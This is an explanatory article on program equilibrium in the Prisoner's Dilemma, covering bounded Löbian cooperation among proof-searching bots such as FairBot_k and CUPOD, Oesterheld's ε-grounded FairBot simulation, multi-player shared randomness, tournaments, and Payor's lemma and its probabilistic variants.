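| FairBot_k (DUPOC) | the opponent cooperates | C | D | C |
| CUPOD | the opponent defects | D | C | D |
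| CIMCIC | if it cooperates, so does the opponent | C | D | C |
| DIMCID | if it cooperates, the opponent defects | D | C | D |

CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", looks like a friendlier version of FairBot_k because it cooperates by default. It never exploits its opponent, since it defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent defects. However, it can be exploited itself. With k = 10, it cooperates with DefectBot because the proof that DefectBot defects is over the length limit. With k = 10^9, it finds the proof and defects. Many readers expected two CUPODs to cooperate more easily than two FairBots.

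Two CUPODs defect against each other. Let p(k) be "CUPOD defects against itself". If there is a proof of p(k) with at most k characters, CUPOD finds it and defects, so p(k) is true. This is the assumption the parametric theorem requires, so CUPOD defects against itself for all large k. Löb's theorem therefore leads to whichever move the programs make when they find a proof, whether that is cooperation or defection.

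Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen between institutions. Two organisations might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, the expectation of defection could become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt FairBot-like policies before revealing their inner workings.

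CIMCIC needs a proof only that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's, which is a weaker requirement than FairBot_k's. It is still unexploitable, because if it cooperates and the implication is true, the opponent cooperates too. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other. For exact copies this is easy to see, since "if I cooperate, so does my copy" has the same statement on both sides. The parametric theorem matters more when CIMCIC plays FairBot_k. A short proof that both cooperate could be extended by a few lines into the proof each program is looking for, so it would lead both to cooperate. The theorem shows that they do cooperate for large k.

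The result also holds when agents cannot be certain of their opponent's move. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot_k that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two of these agents play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% if q is 99%.

### What still lacks a proof

Barasz and colleagues treated limited proof length as a technical detail. They wrote in 2014 that all their tools have equally useful bounded versions, and that all their theorems hold for bounded agents with the right parameters. In April 2021, they posted a revision stating that "bounded analogues of these results have yet to be proved". Critch had by then proved the bounded result for FairBot, but not for modal agents in general. A year later, Critch and colleagues still found it unclear whether existing logic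 was enough to prove the general case.

They could not determine, for example, what happens when FairBot_k plays CUPOD. They conjecture that neither program finds the proof it searches for, so FairBot_k defects and gets 3 while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. The stage-by-stage calculation for modal agents gives this outcome when proof length is unlimited. At stage 0 FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects, and from stage 1 onwards each does the opposite. Proving the result for limited proofs would require showing that one program's search fails and that the other program cannot prove this failure. CUPOD against CIMCIC is open for a similar reason. Without a limit, CUPOD again cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

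FairBot_k against DIMCID is also on their list of open problems, but the parametric theorem seems to settle it. The statement "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID defects, so a few more lines turn a short proof that DIMCID defects into the proof that makes it defect. By the theorem, DIMCID defects for large k, and FairBot_k defects too, because it is unexploitable. This argument does not depend on the opponent's code, so DIMCID should also defect against CooperateBot, although Critch and colleagues say the outcome there is mutual cooperation.

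They also ask whether a bounded PrudentBot exists, and think that existing methods might easily provide one. A natural design would keep PrudentBot's two tests, in PA and PA+1, but limit each search to k characters. A single proof in PA+1 shows that this agent defects against DefectBot for every k, and applying that proof to a particular k takes only about log k characters. When k is large, two such agents should therefore pass each other's second test, and the parametric theorem could show that they pass the first. This is only a sketch, and it covers only that match-up.

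The forum post *yet more modal combat* informally suggests another way to defect against CooperateBot. Its agent uses a weak proof system and a strong one, and it defects because even the weak system can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. Both systems could be searches in PA, with the stronger search allowed much longer proofs. Its limit would have to be long enough for a proof that the weaker search finds nothing, which would check every text within the weaker search's length limit.

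A general solution would be a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths. Critch and colleagues propose using one to extend Barasz and Herreshoff's Haskell program, so that it would report the length of the proof each agent needs as well as the agent's move.

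## Ways to avoid the long proof search

FairBot_k's search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, because each extra character multiplies the number of candidate proofs by the size of the alphabet. With 64 symbols, there are about 4 × 10^180 texts of 100 characters, too many for any computer to check.

### Trying the right proof first

Critch and colleagues reply that the bounded Löb theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If two FairBot_k programs begin their search with the proof that they cooperate, each can check it and cooperate in a tiny fraction of a second. The proof must still pass the checker, so this shortcut does not make FairBot_k exploitable.

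The programmer has to know roughly what the proof will look like, and its details depend on how both programs are written. If the opponent's code differs from what the programmer expected, the stored proof fails the check and the slow search begins.

The shortcut also doesn't help in matches that end in defection. No proof exists that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot_k has to check every text up to the limit before it defects. A practical program would give up much sooner. But the argument that two FairBot_k programs cooperate relies on each one finding a proof whenever one exists within its limit, so a program that gives up early would need some other guarantee of finding the proof it needs.

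Proof assistants such as HOL and Coq, which help people write formal proofs and check every step, already use heuristics to guide their searches. Critch and colleagues expect their results to carry over to heuristic search, but they do not prove it. They pose as an open problem whether two copies of FairBot_k, written in HOL or Coq, can finish and cooperate on a retail computer. They conjecture that this is possible, and also ask how much the two implementations could differ. Giving the programmers more freedom would slow verification.

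A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* sketched a tournament in which the agents are short Lisp-style programs that can call a theorem prover. The prover could be quite weak, as long as it always stops and never certifies a false statement. Ideally it would also recognise statements that refer to the prover itself, since Löbian cooperation depends on them.

### Simulation with a small chance of stopping

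Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019) returns to the idea of running the opponent's program. Two programs that simulate each other never finish, so Oesterheld added an element of chance. The resulting program, ε-grounded FairBot, follows two rules:

- With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its input, and copy its move.

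Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.05. Each time either program runs, it has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately, and otherwise it runs the other. Counting the first program, the chain has 1/ε = 20 levels on average, and only about 0.6% of chains go beyond 100. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

If one player switches to DefectBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. DefectBot's average payoff is then 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, which is 1.1 when ε = 0.05. Switching doesn't beat the payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2. Oesterheld's paper gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses different payoffs, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector.

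Defecting only some of the time does not help the opponent either. If it defects with probability d, its average payoff is 2 − (1 − 2ε)d, which is highest at d = 0 when ε is below 1/2. The opponent also cannot cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both and cannot tell them apart.

Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it averages 1 − ε, while always defecting would get it 1. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat also loses a little to a constant defector in the first round. A larger ε shortens the chain but increases the loss. With ε = 1/2 the chain averages only two levels, but DefectBot then averages 2, as much as it would get by cooperating.

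In the 2026 podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Daniel Filan thought the repeated simulation was wasteful, since its running time grows as ε shrinks while a Löbian proof's does not. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a compiler could recognise when both programs are ε-grounded FairBots. It could then skip the simulation, because every chain ends in cooperation. This brings back a little proof search, but only for a few patterns, much as ordinary compilers check for known optimisations.

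ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld was not sure that this is a mistake if a strategic player wrote the opponent. Such a player might choose at random between CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third program that tests behaviour against the second, and so on. Anyone who defects against CooperateBot gets 3 from it, but then the second program defects against them. In a real tournament, though, Oesterheld would expect most CooperateBots to be the work of people who had not understood the game, and would try to exploit them.

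### Mixing proofs and simulation

Two programmers might choose different methods, one using proofs and the other simulation. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that their programs can still cooperate.

When FairBot plays the simulator ε-grounded FairBot, a proof that the simulator cooperates would make FairBot cooperate. The simulator would then cooperate too, whether it stops early or copies FairBot. PA can prove both steps, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the simulator cooperates, and both agents cooperate. CIMCIC needs only a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against CIMCIC, the argument does not need Löb's theorem, because the simulator's code directly guarantees that it cooperates if CIMCIC does.

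The original PrudentBot defects against ε-grounded FairBot, because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changed PrudentBot's second test to require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 95% when ε = 0.05. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

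These proofs require reasoning about chance in PA, so Oesterheld treats the random choices as a string of bits that the program receives as input. With ε = 1/16, for example, the program cooperates immediately if the first four bits are all 0. Checking each of the 16 possible values of these bits then proves in PA that the program defects against DefectBot for 15 of them.

Any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The theorem is about the idealised proof-based agents, and Oesterheld sets aside the complications of limited proof length. A simulator can still require a long proof search, because to copy FairBot_k's move it has to run FairBot_k, including its entire search.

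### More than two players

With two opponents, a program that simulates both starts two new runs, each of which can start two more. Unless ε is at least 1/2, new runs start faster than old ones stop. A later paper by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, which Oesterheld explained to Filan, solves this by giving all the simulations the same random numbers.

Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program stops and plays a default move. Otherwise it removes that number and passes the rest of the list to every program it simulates. If ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, every branch stops at the fourth level, after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 runs. The number of runs still doubles with each level, but many are identical, so a program that stored the results would need at most three runs per level.

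Programs can also look further back by removing two numbers from the list instead of one, which gives the opponent's move two simulated rounds ago. This allows strategies such as "grim trigger", which defects forever once an opponent has defected.

If the players themselves share the list, these programs can reach any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold them to. The same is true of repeated games, and of programs like CliqueBot that compare source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. The first player accepts this because the alternative is mutual defection, which gives each player 1. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about the result, because it allows many equilibria that are bad for some players.

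It also requires the players to coordinate on the same ε and the same source of randomness, and they may have to punish anyone who makes private random choices. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still stop, but they no longer correspond neatly to strategies in a repeated game.

Without a shared list, the general result fails. Suppose Alice defects with a small probability, and deterring her requires two other players to punish her at the same time. Each of them simulates Alice with their own random numbers, so one may see her defect while the other sees her cooperate. The first then punishes her alone, which may not be enough to deter her.

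### Tournaments

In 2018 Oesterheld wrote a version of ε-grounded FairBot in a Lisp dialect, using a quine to give the program its own source code, for a write-up on testing it in a tournament. The two tournaments that Oesterheld and Filan described in 2026 provide little evidence about the more sophisticated programs. In one, held around 2014, many entries only checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winner contained such words but defected.

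Filan entered a later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold. The entries were short JavaScript programs, and any that ran too long could be disqualified. Many cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string that would mean cooperation on its own. Players could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to pick a likely winner, submit programs that cooperated only with it, and bet on it.

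Oesterheld also suggested experiments with language models. A player's program could be a prompt for a particular model, and the opponent could read the prompt but could not learn much from the model's weights. This would test what happens when players have only partial information about each other, rather than Löbian cooperation, which depends on proofs about the complete program.

### Payor's lemma

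In 2023 Critch published a shorter way to prove cooperation, using a lemma by James Payor:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is "trustworthy" if □x → x, meaning that it will cooperate if there is a proof that it will. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it is provably trustworthy, and concludes that it cooperates. The proof has six steps:

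1. PA proves x → (□x → x), because if x is true, then it is true whatever else holds.
2. PA therefore proves □x → □(□x → x), since anyone with a proof of x can extend it to a proof of □x → x.
3. By assumption, PA proves □(□x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x → x, so the group is trustworthy.
5. Step 4 is itself a proof of □x → x, and PA can verify it. PA therefore proves □(□x → x).
6. Steps 3 and 5 give x.

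Unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem, Payor's argument needs no self-referential sentence like ψ(k). Critch counted about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* uses a different measure, the number of nested levels at which one agent imagines the other. Payor's argument needs two levels, while Löb's needs four.

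A proof one third as long would reduce the time for a brute-force search to its cube root. If the original proof took 10,000 characters in an alphabet of 64 symbols, the number of candidates would fall from about 2^60,000 to about 2^20,000, but the search would still be hopeless. The six steps also do not account for proof lengths, so agents with limited searches need a separate argument.

Payor's lemma works well for groups. Let E be the statement that Alice, Bob and Carol's programs all cooperate. Each program cooperates if and only if it can prove that if E is provable, then E is true. If all three find such a proof, they all cooperate, so E is true. This implication is the assumption of Payor's lemma, so E is provable and everyone cooperates. The programs can use different proof systems, as long as each includes PA and "provable" means provable in all of them.

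Now suppose Carol submits DefectBot. E is then false, and PA can prove this. To show that E is true if provable, the other programs would have to prove that E has no proof. That would prove their own proof systems consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. They find no proof, so they defect.

The Kripke-frames post first presented the two-player version as a new kind of FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, so does my opponent". According to the same author's July 2026 follow-up, "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot", and *Is there only one FairBot?*, this agent is equivalent to the original FairBot. If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, it also proves the conditional. Conversely, if the agent finds a proof of the conditional, PA can verify that the agent will cooperate, which establishes the "if" part and so proves that the opponent cooperates.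 In PA with unlimited proofs, Payor's lemma therefore gives a simpler argument for cooperation but not a new agent.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Real agents rarely have proofs about each other, so a version that used probabilities would be more useful, but Löb's theorem does not carry over well to probabilities. Abram Demski explains in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that someone can be very confident that their belief about x is accurate without thinking x likely, for example if they believe x is almost certainly false. By contrast, PA can prove □x → x only if it also proves x.

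Payor's lemma looks more promising. Let □_p x mean that an agent gives x a probability above p. An agent can be confident of x and of "if x, then y" but less confident of y. If x and the conditional each have a probability of 91%, y could have a probability of only 82%. But Payor's proof uses this kind of reasoning only in step 2, where the conditional is logically certain, so y is at least as probable as x.

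Demski proved a probabilistic version of Payor's Lemma in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023). He conjectured that some version would work for many theories in which agents assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities, but called his theorem "only very limited evidence" for this. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), Kumar tried to derive the lemma in one such theory, which Paul Christiano had helped develop.

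Kumar's agents can have different thresholds for cooperating. Suppose three agents have thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. Each considers the statement "if the group's cooperation is more than 95% likely, we will all cooperate", and cooperates if it gives this statement a probability above its own threshold. Once the statement is more than 95% likely, all three cooperate. If the probabilistic lemma holds, they do cooperate.

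The derivation assumes that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski pointed out in a comment that this is false. Let L be the sentence "L has a probability below 1". If its probability were below 1, L would be true and the theory would give it probability 1, which is a contradiction. L must therefore have probability 1, although it is false and the theory does not prove it. Kumar later added a note that the post's framing was "somewhat confused and should not be taken literally", but stood by some of the core intuitions.

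Replacing "provable" with "has probability 1" throughout the argument would not repair it, because the conclusion would be only that cooperation has probability 1. A statement can have probability 1 and still be false, as L shows.

In November 2025, Demski still did not know how to turn the probabilistic lemma into a procedure for making decisions. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.
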